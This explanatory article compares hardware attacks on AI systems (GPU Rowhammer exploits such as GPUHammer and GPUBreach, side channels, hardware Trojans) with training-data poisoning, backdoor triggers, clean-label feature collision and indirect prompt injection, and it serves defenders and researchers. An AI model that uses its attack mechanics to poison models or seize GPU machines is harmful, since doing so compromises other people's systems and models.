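# The shift from hardware attacks to training-data attacks on AI systems

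## The claim of a shift and the parts of an AI system that can be attacked

An AI system consists of a model and the hardware that runs it. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. During training, a program works through many examples and adjusts the weights until the model does well on them. An attacker who wants to steal, break or steer the system can target the hardware, especially the memory and the accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built to do a model's arithmetic fast. The attacker can instead tamper with the examples, so that training damages the weights. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

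Some engineers believe that attackers are moving from hardware towards training data. In 2025 seven hardware security specialists discussed this at a roundtable that the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering published in three parts. In the first part, *AI*, Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, said that the field had moved from "just pure hardware attacks" to a new era of attacking the training data "as well", and that the impact was increasing. His "as well" means that data attacks add to hardware attacks, and in the same answer he listed physical attacks as a current threat, saying that it takes little interference to push a model in a chosen direction and that many people are trying it. His evidence for the move towards data was more about defenders than attackers. He said that a few years ago developers took any training data they could get, and that organisations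 are now forming to certify it.

In the next part, Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Tradeoffs*, Harrison described the change differently. He had asked silicon providers where they saw most of their attacks, and was surprised that they named the supply chain, ahead of the chip or the device. Manufacturers who once built, tested and packaged silicon in one secure place now combine chiplets (small dies that share a package) from all over the world, and Harrison called training data "just another element in that supply chain". On this account, attackers are moving from the finished product towards its suppliers, which exposes silicon suppliers as much as data suppliers.

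Mike Borza, a security scientist at the chip-design company Synopsys, said that someone who can change a model at the hardware level can do the same kinds of things as someone who poisons its training data, since both change how the model behaves. But a poisoner acts before the model exists and may never touch the victim's machines, and the poisoning affects every copy of the model. A hardware attacker needs some foothold on or near the device and may alter only the copy running there.

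Scott Best of Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, wanted more attention for models already in use. A company may spend tens of millions of dollars training a model and then ship it in cars or cameras, where the weights sit in storage, travel between processor and memory, and leak through side channels (a chip's timing, power use or emissions). Anyone who recovers the weights gets the model without paying for the training. In an earlier Semiconductor Engineering article, Best had already compared weights to the configuration files of programmable chips, which competitors also have reason to copy.

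Serge Leef of Microsoft said companies are less often training general models further on their own documents. Instead, they have the model look up information in a document store when a question comes in, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Leef liked this because a company's secrets stay on its own premises. A company that does no training has no training set of its own for an attacker to corrupt, but it still depends on the data behind the general model, and attackers have a reason to tamper with its document store. In the last part of the discussion, Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns*, Leef added that big models tolerate some poisoned data while small ones are more vulnerable. That guess fits poorly with a 2025 experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested.

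These claims are professional opinion. Nobody on the panel gave a count of either kind of attack, and most of the panellists work for companies that sell chips, design tools or test equipment. The vocabulary was also loose. The printed answer from Nicole Fern, an analyst at the test-equipment maker Keysight, equates data poisoning with jailbreaking (getting a finished model to break its safety rules), but an editor inserted the words that join the two. Harrison's example of bad data in the earlier article was a false speed limit fed to a car's driver-assistance system, which deceives a finished model without affecting its training.

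### From web page to running model

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually acquire data, clean and deduplicate it, and then train a language model in several phases. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a mid-sized model, describes the early steps in enough detail to show who would have the opportunity to interfere. Nothing suggests that anyone interfered with this model.

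**Collection.** The developers used 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the web data, they processed Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, up to October 2025. Anyone who can publish or edit a web page can try to get text into such a collection. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

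**Curation.** The JoyAI developers then blocked known malicious domains, kept only pages that a classifier confidently identified as English or Chinese, removed prohibited content and near-duplicates, and filtered the rest for quality. The quality filters used models adapted from Qwen, a model family from another developer. Most of these steps are meant to make the data cleaner and better, and there is no obvious reason they would remove a poisoned page that reads like ordinary prose and comes from a domain with no record of abuse. Curation also adds people who could do harm, including employees with access to the filtering code and the supplier of the scoring model. Vassilev and colleagues count data collection and scoring among the dependencies that AI adds to the ordinary software supply chain.

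**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training. A program feeds the curated text to the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token better. Outsiders get no new way to attack at this stage, beyond whatever they planted earlier. But an insider, or a firm contracted to do the training, could alter the training code, a library it relies on, or the random-number generator. It is hard for anyone else to check the result afterwards. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that many developers who publish a model's weights leave out the exact data mixture, the filters, the training order and the sources they rejected.

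**Post-training.** A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on smaller, chosen datasets. These contain example answers that people have written and comparisons in which people mark the better of two answers. Developers may recruit many contributors, any of whom could submit poisoned examples. Because these datasets are small, one person can supply a far larger share of them than of a web crawl.

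**Release and reuse.** Developers often publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, which others download and train further. A malicious supplier can offer a checkpoint with hostile behaviour already in it. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning, because the attacker controls the weights directly and doesn't need to tamper with the training data.

**Running the model.** Finally, someone loads the weights onto an accelerator in a data centre or a device. Anyone who has physical access to the machine or can run a program on it could now attack the model. They may read the weights through a side channel or corrupt them, for instance with Rowhammer, which changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. The chip's makers could have tampered with it earlier, during design and manufacture. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*,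 guidance that agencies in eight countries issued in March 2026, describes most of these hardware risks as similar to those in conventional computer systems, although accelerators add more places to attack because they have their own drivers and firmware.

Protection at this last step does little to secure the earlier ones. Mohit Arora of the chip company Synaptics told Semiconductor Engineering that developers can encrypt and sign the weights and decrypt them only in a protected environment, but that this does not fully prevent poisoning, which happens offline. A valid signature proves that the weights are the ones the developer produced, even if the developer trained them on poisoned data. Best said on the same occasion that there is currently no clear way to authenticate training data the way engineers authenticate code.

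### What attackers damage, and how researchers measure it

Security engineers sort attacks by the property that they violate, and Fern thought that pretty much all threats to AI systems fit the three traditional ones:

- Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. A competitor who reads the flash chip of a device and copies the model's weights violates it.
- Integrity means that the system does what its owners intend. It fails when a poisoned coding assistant suggests insecure code.
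- Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can harm it with inputs that make a model burn so much computation and energy that its answers come late.

For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model. Hardware attacks and data attacks can share the same goals, so they have to be distinguished by where the attacker intervened. The NIST taxonomy has forms of poisoning under every goal, and its examples of model theft include one that used Rowhammer.

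From here on, data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Models also go wrong without an attacker, because their data was poor or has become outdated. The AI data security guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies treats that kind of drift as a separate risk from poisoned data.

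Poisoning can make a model generally worse or change its answers on a few chosen subjects. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a pattern or a circumstance, such as a small square of white pixels for an image classifier. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

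Two numbers recur in experiments on poisoning. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned:

poison rate = poisoned items ÷ all items in the training data

The items can be documents or tokens, and the choice matters. Suppose an attacker places 100 documents in a set of one million. The rate by documents is 0.01%. If the poisoned documents are half as long as the average one, the rate by tokens is only about 0.005%. The attack success rate describes the outcome:

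attack success rate = triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted ÷ all triggered test inputs

If a model misbehaves on 180 of 200 inputs that contain the trigger, the attack success rate is 90%. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the same model misbehaves without the trigger. If that rate is also 90%, the model is broken and there is no backdoor.

### Stolen data and planted text

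People also use "attacks on training data" to mean theft of the data. In training data extraction, the attacker queries a trained model until it repeats passages it memorised. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who gave language models a single sentence of a New York Times article and recovered further fragments of the text step by step. Extraction harms the people who own the data or appear in it, but doesn't change the model. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries, whereas a poisoner needs control over some of the data before training.

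Indirect prompt injection is closer to poisoning, because it also involves planting text for a model to take in, but the model has already been trained. It reads the planted text while doing a job, for instance in a web page it is summarising or in a company's document store, and follows the instructions it finds there. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel. Removing the planted text makes later readings safe, whereas poison that has gone through training stays in the weights even after the source document is deleted. One web page can serve both purposes if an assistant reads it today and a crawler collects it for next year's model. NCSC New Zealand mentions indirect prompt injection as one use of poisoned data, so surveys and incident counts that rest on such definitions may mix the two.

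### Three readings of "shift"

The panel gave no hint that hardware attacks are in decline. Its members spent much of their time on new ways to attack chips, such as through the exposed connections between chiplets and the temperature sensors inside them. The discussion therefore doesn't support the strongest reading of the shift, which is that data attacks have replaced hardware attacks.

Harrison's words support the more modest reading that data attacks have been added to hardware attacks, which continue as before. Data poisoning is old. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and to 2008, against a spam filter. For there to be a shift, the use of poisoning against real systems would have to be new. NCSC New Zealand states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but it relies on earlier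 joint reporting and names no case. NIST found more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning from 2021 to July 2024, but that count shows what researchers have been working on and is little evidence of what attackers do.

Data attacks may also have become more harmful, whether or not they have become more common. Harrison said their impact has grown, and Vassilev and colleagues write that the impacts of attacks on machine learning have been "increasing steadily". But their statement covers jailbreaks and manipulated inputs as well as poisoning, and they leave attacks on the underlying platforms to other taxonomies, so it does not compare data attacks with hardware attacks. Such a comparison would need to establish how a successful attack of each kind affects its victims and how many people depend on the affected model.

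## Attacks on the chips and memory that run AI models

Attackers can target the hardware of an AI system in three main ways. They can induce faults, which make the machine store or compute something wrong. They can use side channels, measuring what the machine leaks while it runs. Or they can hide a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit, in a chip before it is sold. Fault attacks have advanced fastest recently. In 2025 researchers flipped a few bits in a graphics card's memory, and by the spring of 2026 they could use the same weakness to take over the whole computer.

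### How Rowhammer flips bits

Someone with physical access to a device can cause faults by disturbing its supply voltage or firing a laser at the chip. Rowhammer requires only software, which makes it a bigger concern for shared machines.

The main memory of a computer or graphics card is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read or write a bit, the memory has to activate the whole row that contains it. The charges leak, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second.

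Activating a row slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their charges leak faster. A few activations do no harm, but if a program activates the same row many thousands of times before the next refresh, a weak cell in a neighbouring row may flip to the opposite value. The program never writes to that neighbouring row, so write permissions don't prevent the change.

Researchers first reported the effect publicly in 2014, and it has become easier to trigger as manufacturers pack cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that DDR3 memory needed about 139,000 activations, while the later DDR4 needs about 10,000. Manufacturers have added a defence called target row refresh. A small tracker inside the memory chip looks for rows that a program activates unusually often, and refreshes their neighbours early. The tracker can only follow a few rows, so attackers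 also activate many decoy rows to keep it from detecting the one used in the attack.

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The target was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, a type of DRAM made for graphics cards. NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses share a bank, so Lin and colleagues worked it out from timing, since switching between two rows in the same bank takes slightly longer than switching between banks. GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds to respond, compared with 60 for a CPU's memory, so a single thread could not activate rows often enough and the researchers ran many threads in parallel. Bits flipped only when they hammered at least 17 rows together, which suggests that the memory's Rowhammer defense tracks 16 rows.

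The attack had little margin. The card issues about 16,000 refresh commands in each 23-millisecond cycle. The researchers could fit 24 activations between commands, one for each row in the attack pattern, so each row received about 16,000 per cycle. The most sensitive cell they found needed 12,300 to flip. They hammered four banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips in total.

### What one wrong bit does to a model

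Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*. For ordinary values,

weight = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

A weight of 0.5 equals 2^(−1), so *m* is 0 and *e* is 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the leftmost exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *e*, making it 30 (11110 in binary). The weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768, which is 65,536 times its former value. Most weights are smaller than 1, so this one dominates the sums it enters, and the error spreads through the later layers.

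Most other flips matter far less. For example, flipping the lowest bit of the fraction turns 0.5 into about 0.5005. Any weight smaller than 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, so only a flip from 0 to 1 can do this kind of damage.

The GPUHammer experiments show the same contrast between exponent and fraction bits. Lin and colleagues tested four of their eight flips on five well-known image classifiers. Two hit the top exponent bit and ruined every model. The accuracy of ResNet50, the best of the five, dropped from about 80% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two flips hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

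The published figures are the worst result of 50 attempts per model, each with a different weight placed on the weak bit. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy 99% of a model's accuracy, so the attacker generally did not need all 50. The other conditions helped the attacker more. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, with error correction switched off. The victim's software used a memory manager that immediately hands freed memory to the next program, which let the attacker choose where the weights went. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged, because none of the eight flips could reach their top exponent bit. An operator would also soon notice the attack, because the classifier would get nearly everything wrong.

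### From damaged data to control of the machine

Three teams at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy presented attacks on page tables rather than on a model's weights. Page tables are lists that map the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory. A program normally can't edit its page tables, which keeps it out of other programs' memory. But NVIDIA cards store page tables in the same memory as everything else, so Rowhammer can reach them.

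The three attacks share a basic design. The attacker first finds a weak bit, then arranges memory so that the driver places one of the attacker's page tables over it. Hammering the nearby rows changes an address in that table to point to another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker can then edit this second table like ordinary data and use it to reach any location in the card's memory.

Each page table entry also records whether an address belongs to the graphics card or to the main computer. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues changed that field to read and write all of the CPU's memory. This took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials, once they had mapped a card's weak bits. *GeForge*, by Wan, describes a similar attack that needs a single bit flip and gives the attacker root access (full administrator control).

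Computers can block this last step with an IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of the CPU's memory a device may touch. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only when the IOMMU is off, as it often is by default on Ubuntu. The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works with the IOMMU on. It uses the one area that the IOMMU has to leave open, the buffers through which the card exchanges data with its driver. NVIDIA's driver used the values it found there without checking them. The researchers planted a false message length, which made the driver overwrite protected memory and gave them root access. NVIDIA can fix this flaw by adding checks to the driver, but the fix would not stop the bit flips or protect the card's own memory.

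An attacker who controls the graphics card's memory can steal or sabotage the models running on it. Lin and colleagues copied the weights of a language model while it was answering requests. They also recovered a secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. In another test, they changed a single instruction in the NVIDIA maths library that five classifiers relied on, without altering the classifiers' weights. All five fell to about 0.1% accuracy, and their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights for tampering would not have revealed the cause, and users cannot see the code in the card's memory.

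An attacker with this kind of access could presumably also replace the weights, which somewhat supports Borza's view that tampering with hardware can achieve the same results as poisoning data. But the change would last only until someone reloaded the model.

### What error-correcting memory does and costs

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer has been to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores check bits alongside the data. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from their experiments that the A6000 keeps one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. What happens next depends on how many of those bits are wrong:

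- One wrong bit produces a mismatch that identifies its position, and the memory controller flips it back.
- Two wrong bits produce a mismatch that fits no single error. The controller knows that the data is bad but can't repair it.
- Three wrong bits can look exactly like a single error somewhere else. The controller then "corrects" a fourth bit that was right all along, and reports a successful repair.

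ECC's check bits take up 6.25% of the memory. GPUHammer found that ECC also reduced the A6000's memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. These cards come with ECC switched off, and GPUBreach found two cloud providers renting them out that way.

ECC was enough to stop the first four attacks because they caused only a few flips among the hundred-odd million bytes of a bank, so two flips almost never fell within the same 16 bytes. GPUThor changed this by producing far more flips. Earlier attacks had activated the important row about as rarely as the decoys. Lin and colleagues discovered that the tracker acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, which let them activate the important row 6.6 times per interval, or up to 110,000 times per refresh cycle. On their A6000, the older GPUHammer method produced 22 flips in four banks, and GPUThor produced 57,247.

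At that density, some flips fall close together. The researchers turned on ECC, hammered four banks of the A6000 and found 94 errors that the card could detect but not repair, about one for every hour of hammering. Each error stops every program on the card and forces a reset, so an attacker could keep a shared machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. They also found one triple error that the card wrongly treated as repaired.

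Both kinds of error led to root access. The triple error triggers no alert, so the attackers could proceed as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on. A double error leaves less time, because the card shuts down its programs about 10 milliseconds after detecting it. That was still long enough to take over a computer whose IOMMU was off.

ECC is still worth switching on. GPUThor needed about a minute to take over each of the four card models tested without ECC, but finding a usable error with ECC on took four days, and an administrator could spot the attempt by watching the card's error counts. The ECC result also comes from a single triple error on one A6000, in a machine that the attackers had to themselves. The more fragile A5000 might do worse, but the researchers could not test it with ECC on because they had only rented cards, which did not let them change the setting.

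Better protection would have to come from the memory itself. Newer standards include a counter for every row, which decoys can't overwhelm. Driver developers could also keep page tables physically apart from users' data. Giving each customer a separate card protects customers from one another, but the page-table attacks also let an ordinary program gain administrator access on a single-user machine.

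### Which cards are affected

Secondary accounts of these attacks give different counts of bit flips because they describe different attacks on different cards. GPUHammer produced eight flips across four memory banks of one A6000. GeForge produced 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

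Total bit flips are hard to compare because the teams hammered different amounts of memory. GeForge found 2.2 flips per bank of an A6000, only slightly more than GPUHammer's 2. The table uses the per-bank figures that Lin and colleagues collected for all five attacks.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips per bank (A6000) | What the attackers gained | Works with IOMMU on | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
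| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Not relevant | No |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 2.2 | Root access | No | No |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | Root access | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | All of the CPU's memory | No | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 14,311 | Root access | Yes, with a triple error | Yes |

Cards of the same model also differ a lot. Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000s and found flips on 16 of them, ranging from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte. Their often-quoted average of 129 flips per bank covers those 16 cards, while the 94.8 in the table comes from one card.

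All the cards in the table belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. Hu and colleagues found no flips on eight cards of the next generation, Ada, and GPUThor failed on several Ada models too. But NVIDIA's security notice lists generations up to Blackwell as possibly affected.

Large models mostly run on data-centre cards with a different kind of DRAM, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). There seems to be no published Rowhammer attack on such a card. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30. These results are weak evidence that HBM is safe, because GPUThor hammered only 1 GB of the A30's memory, used patterns developed for other memory, and did not test the newer H100 or Blackwell cards. Researchers with laboratory equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, not many more than GDDR6 needs. Newer HBM has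 error correction built into each chip, which makes an attack harder and may also hide single flips from researchers.

This rate of progress is evidence against the idea that attacks on data have replaced attacks on hardware, at least in research. At first, the attack required a badly configured shared card. Within about a year, an ordinary program could carry it out on a card with the recommended protection. But the researchers ran these experiments on machines they owned or rented, so the results don't show how often criminals or governments use Rowhammer.

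### Side channels

A side-channel attack leaves the model intact. The attacker works backwards from the measurements to the secret values that influenced them.

An attacker with physical access can hold a probe close to the chip. Switching transistors give off a faint electromagnetic signal that varies with the numbers they process. In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Horváth and colleagues used this signal to extract weights from image-recognition networks on NVIDIA Jetson boards, small GPU-equipped computers built into products such as robots and cameras.

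Correlation analysis recovers a model piece by piece. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records the chip's signal each time. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker calculates what the chip would have computed and how strong the signal should have been. Only the predictions for the correct value rise and fall with the recordings. Once the attacker knows the weights of one layer, they can calculate its outputs and start on the next.

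This is the danger that Best described for models shipped in cars and cameras. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't remove it, because the chip has to decrypt them before it can compute. Designers can shield the chip, shuffle the order of operations or mix random numbers into the calculation, but these defences usually make the system slower or more expensive. The attack is less of a threat to a language model in a data centre, where outsiders can't get near the chip and there are billions of weights to recover.

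Other side channels require only a program on the same machine, or sometimes just the ability to time the machine's responses. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes one that researchers at North Carolina State University found in the matrix accelerator of some Intel server CPUs. The processor saves power by switching off idle parts of the accelerator, which delays the next calculation while they power back on. An attacker who measures the delay can tell whether a model has used the accelerator recently.

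Some models stop early when they are confident of an answer, and models tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training, so the timing gives a clue as to whether a particular example was in the training set. On one language-type model, the researchers guessed correctly 81% of the time. The attacker must already have the example to test, so the attack doesn't recover the training data itself. But even a yes or no can be sensitive, for instance if the training set consists of patients' records. Keeping the accelerator powered would prevent the attack but waste energy.

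Shared graphics cards also leak information. Virtual machines on the same GPU may share its TLBs, small caches of recent address translations, so one machine's activity affects how quickly another gets its translations. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) used these timing differences to spy on one virtual machine from another. They note that researchers have rarely studied such leaks, even though remote-desktop services and other products already run customers' sensitive work on virtualised GPUs. A provider can avoid the problem by giving each customer a whole card, but then loses the savings from sharing.

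### Hardware Trojans

To plant a hardware Trojan, an attacker has to change a chip before it leaves the factory. A dishonest engineer, a company that supplies part of the design, or the foundry that makes the chip could do it. This is much harder than running a program on a rented GPU, but the Trojan would be in every chip made from the altered design, and no software update could remove it.

A hardware Trojan usually has two parts: a trigger, which is a small circuit that detects a rare event, and a payload, which is the circuit that does the harm. In an AI accelerator, the trigger might respond to a specific pattern in the input data, and the payload might corrupt the result of a multiplication or leak the model's weights. Some researchers have split a backdoor between the chip and the model so that neither looks suspicious alone.

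Ordinary testing is unlikely to set off a good trigger. If the trigger compares 64 wires with a fixed pattern, a random input has a one in 2^64 chance of matching. At a billion tests per second, a match would take almost 600 years on average.

In *A2* (2016), Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built an even smaller trigger into a working processor. It was a capacitor that gained a little charge whenever a particular wire switched. In normal use the charge leaked away, but a program written to switch the wire rapidly could fill the capacitor. The payload then gave that program full control of the processor.

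Inspectors can look for Trojans by taking a chip apart, photographing its layers with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. Puschner and colleagues tested this on four manufactured chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One group made 40 small changes to the design files, and another group found 37 of them by comparing the files with images of the chips. The three missed changes were all in the design of the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four. Current AI accelerators have much smaller features. The inspection also destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample, and it can't detect a Trojan that the attacker added to the original design.

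There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a Trojan in a commercial AI accelerator. The evidence comes from Trojans that researchers built themselves, which shows that such attacks are feasible but not how common they are. Since a well-made Trojan would be hard to find, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

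## How corrupted training data changes a model

Poisoned data changes a model through the developer's own training program, which processes the planted examples like all the others. How much the model changes, and whether anyone notices, depends on the amount of poisoned data and the attacker's goal.

### Training on a mixture

Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, the loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the average loss as small as possible. At each step it computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the average loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little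 in the direction that reduces the loss.

Nothing in this calculation depends on who wrote an example or why. If poison makes up a share ε of the training data, the program minimises

L(θ) = (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poison(θ)

where L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on the clean and the poisoned examples. Language models usually average the loss over tokens, so ε here is the poison rate by tokens.

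Suppose the weights θ₀ minimise the clean loss. If ε is small, the weights that minimise the mixture lie close to θ₀:

θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹g

Here *g* is the gradient of the poison loss minus the gradient of the clean loss, both at θ₀. It measures how strongly, and in which direction, the poisoned examples push the weights. *H* is the curvature of the clean loss, or how sharply that loss bends upwards as the weights move away from θ₀. Multiplying by H⁻¹ in effect divides by this curvature, so the same poison moves the weights much further in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat than in directions where it bends sharply and the clean examples keep the weights near θ₀.

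The formula holds because the gradient of the mixture must be zero at its minimum. Near θ₀, the clean examples contribute a gradient of about H(θ − θ₀) and the poison adds about εg. Setting the sum to zero gives the shift.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which estimates the mean of some measurements, and its loss on a measurement *x* is (θ − x)². The clean measurements average 0, and the attacker adds measurements of 10 at a poison rate of ε. The loss is lowest at the overall mean, 10ε, so the estimate moves from 0 to 0.1 at a poison rate of 1% and to 0.2 at 2%. The general formula gives the same result, since H is 2 and g is −20, making the shift −ε × (−20)/2 = 10ε.

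The estimate shifts in proportion to the poison rate, but the added squared error on clean measurements grows with the square of that rate. It is 0.1² = 0.01 at a poison rate of 1% and 0.2² = 0.04 at 2%. The same happens in a model with many weights, because the clean loss is flat at its minimum and a small shift in the weights barely raises it. The added loss is about (ε²/2) · gᵀH⁻¹g.

### The damage measured in language models

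*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proved that damage normally scales as ε² if the losses are smooth functions of the weights and the clean model sits at a proper minimum. In special cases, damage can scale as a higher power of ε, but that power is always a whole number.

Their own language models did not behave this way. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on between 8.7 and 39.9 billion tokens, using the openly published OLMo design. The poison was a set of short chats with a fixed trigger in the user's message. The assistant in these chats replied with gibberish in some runs and with French translations of English documents in others. They also trained a clean model of the same size for the same time as each poisoned one, and compared the two on clean text.

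They measured damage by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

The exponent *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. It determines how much removing some of the poison reduces the damage. If *a* is 2, removing 99% of the poison reduces the damage by a factor of 10,000, but if *a* were 1.5, the factor would be only 1,000. In that case, a developer who extrapolated the quadratic rule from high poison rates to low ones would underestimate the harm.

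Halder and colleagues attribute the odd exponents to heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Training can clip every example at a cutoff τ to limit its influence. Lowering τ reduces the harm each poisoned example can do but also discards information from rare clean examples, so the best cutoff depends on the poison rate.

They proved that this produces fractional exponents in a simplified regression model, where the chance that an example's size exceeds *t* is t^(−q). If there is plenty of data for every weight, the added error is about

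(A · τ^(1−q) + B · ε · τ)²

The A term is the clean information lost to clipping, and the B term is the influence of the poison. The two terms are about equal at the best cutoff, which makes τ proportional to ε^(−1/q) and the error proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2 the exponent is 1, so doubling the amount of poison doubles the error.

If each weight depends on only a few examples, a single poisoned example can determine a weight's value, because there is too little clean data to counteract it. The exponent then becomes q/(q + 2). When q = 2, this is 0.5, so removing three quarters of the poison only halves the damage. Simulations of the regression model matched both exponents.

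The link to language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training acts as the cutoff. Training changes the weights quickly along directions in which the loss is steep and hardly at all along flat ones, so a run of limited length leaves the flattest directions unlearned. In a longer run, the model learns more from the clean data, but the poison also moves the weights further. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss for one model with 168 million weights and found signs of the many nearly flat directions that the argument requires. The argument also rests on assumptions they have not tested, including that their runs happened to end near the point where the benefit of learning more from the clean data balances the harm from the poison.

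A simpler cause may be that developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Away from the minimum, the damage also has a part proportional to ε. Over a limited range of poison rates, the sum of a linear and a quadratic part can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues considered the linear part and concluded that it doesn't explain the exponents of their stronger models. Fits to five model sizes seem too little evidence to rule it out.

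The experiments also provide little evidence about how much poisoned data a backdoor requires, because they measured the average quality of clean text and used higher poison rates than researchers normally use for backdoors. The 250-document result suggests that the number of poisoned documents may matter more for a backdoor than their share of the training data.

### What attackers use poison for

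Some attackers want the model to get worse at everything. The simplest method is label flipping, or giving training examples the wrong labels. The 2008 attack on a spam filter was more careful. According to NIST, the researchers created spam emails full of words common in legitimate mail, so the filter learned to block legitimate mail too. An attack like this usually shows up in standard performance measures, because the model fails on ordinary inputs.

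Lowering a model's overall accuracy tends to require a lot of poisoned data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 papers in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. They found that such attacks on deep neural networks assumed control of a large fraction of the training data, and they considered it unclear whether the attacks would work in practice. An attacker can also make a model less useful without making it less accurate. The survey describes "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer.

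In a targeted attack, the model fails only on inputs that the attacker chose in advance. It might recognise stop signs in general but mistake one particular stop sign for a speed limit sign. The attacker doesn't have to alter that sign afterwards, but does have to know roughly what input the model will receive. Some versions target a group of similar inputs.

A backdoor works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger. In images, the trigger can be a small patch, a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, or an ordinary object such as sunglasses. For text, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists particular tokens, whole sentences and styles of writing as triggers. A style is harder to search for than a strange word because no single string identifies it.

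Whatever the goal, an attacker may have to get poisoned examples past people who check the labels. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct. This also suits cases where the attacker doesn't control the labels. For example, an attacker can submit files to a malware database, but antivirus software labels them as malicious or harmless.

One clean-label method, feature collision, exploits the way a neural network represents images. The network converts an image *x* into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, and a final layer chooses a label from them. Suppose the attacker wants the model to misread a stop sign *z*. The attacker starts from a picture *x* of a speed-limit sign and looks for a small change δ that minimises

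‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖²

A person looking at the altered picture still sees a speed limit sign, so its label is correct, but the network computes nearly the same features for it as for the stop sign. Training on the picture adjusts the final layer to classify such features as a speed limit sign, so the network then gives the stop sign that label too.

This attack works best if the attacker knows the feature extractor φ exactly and the victim trains only the final layer. If the victim trains the whole network, φ changes and may no longer map the two images to similar features. Later attacks reduced this problem by using poison designed against several networks at once.

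During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token of a document, so whoever writes the document also determines the answers the model is trained on. Pretraining has no separate labelling step that could catch a wrong answer.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

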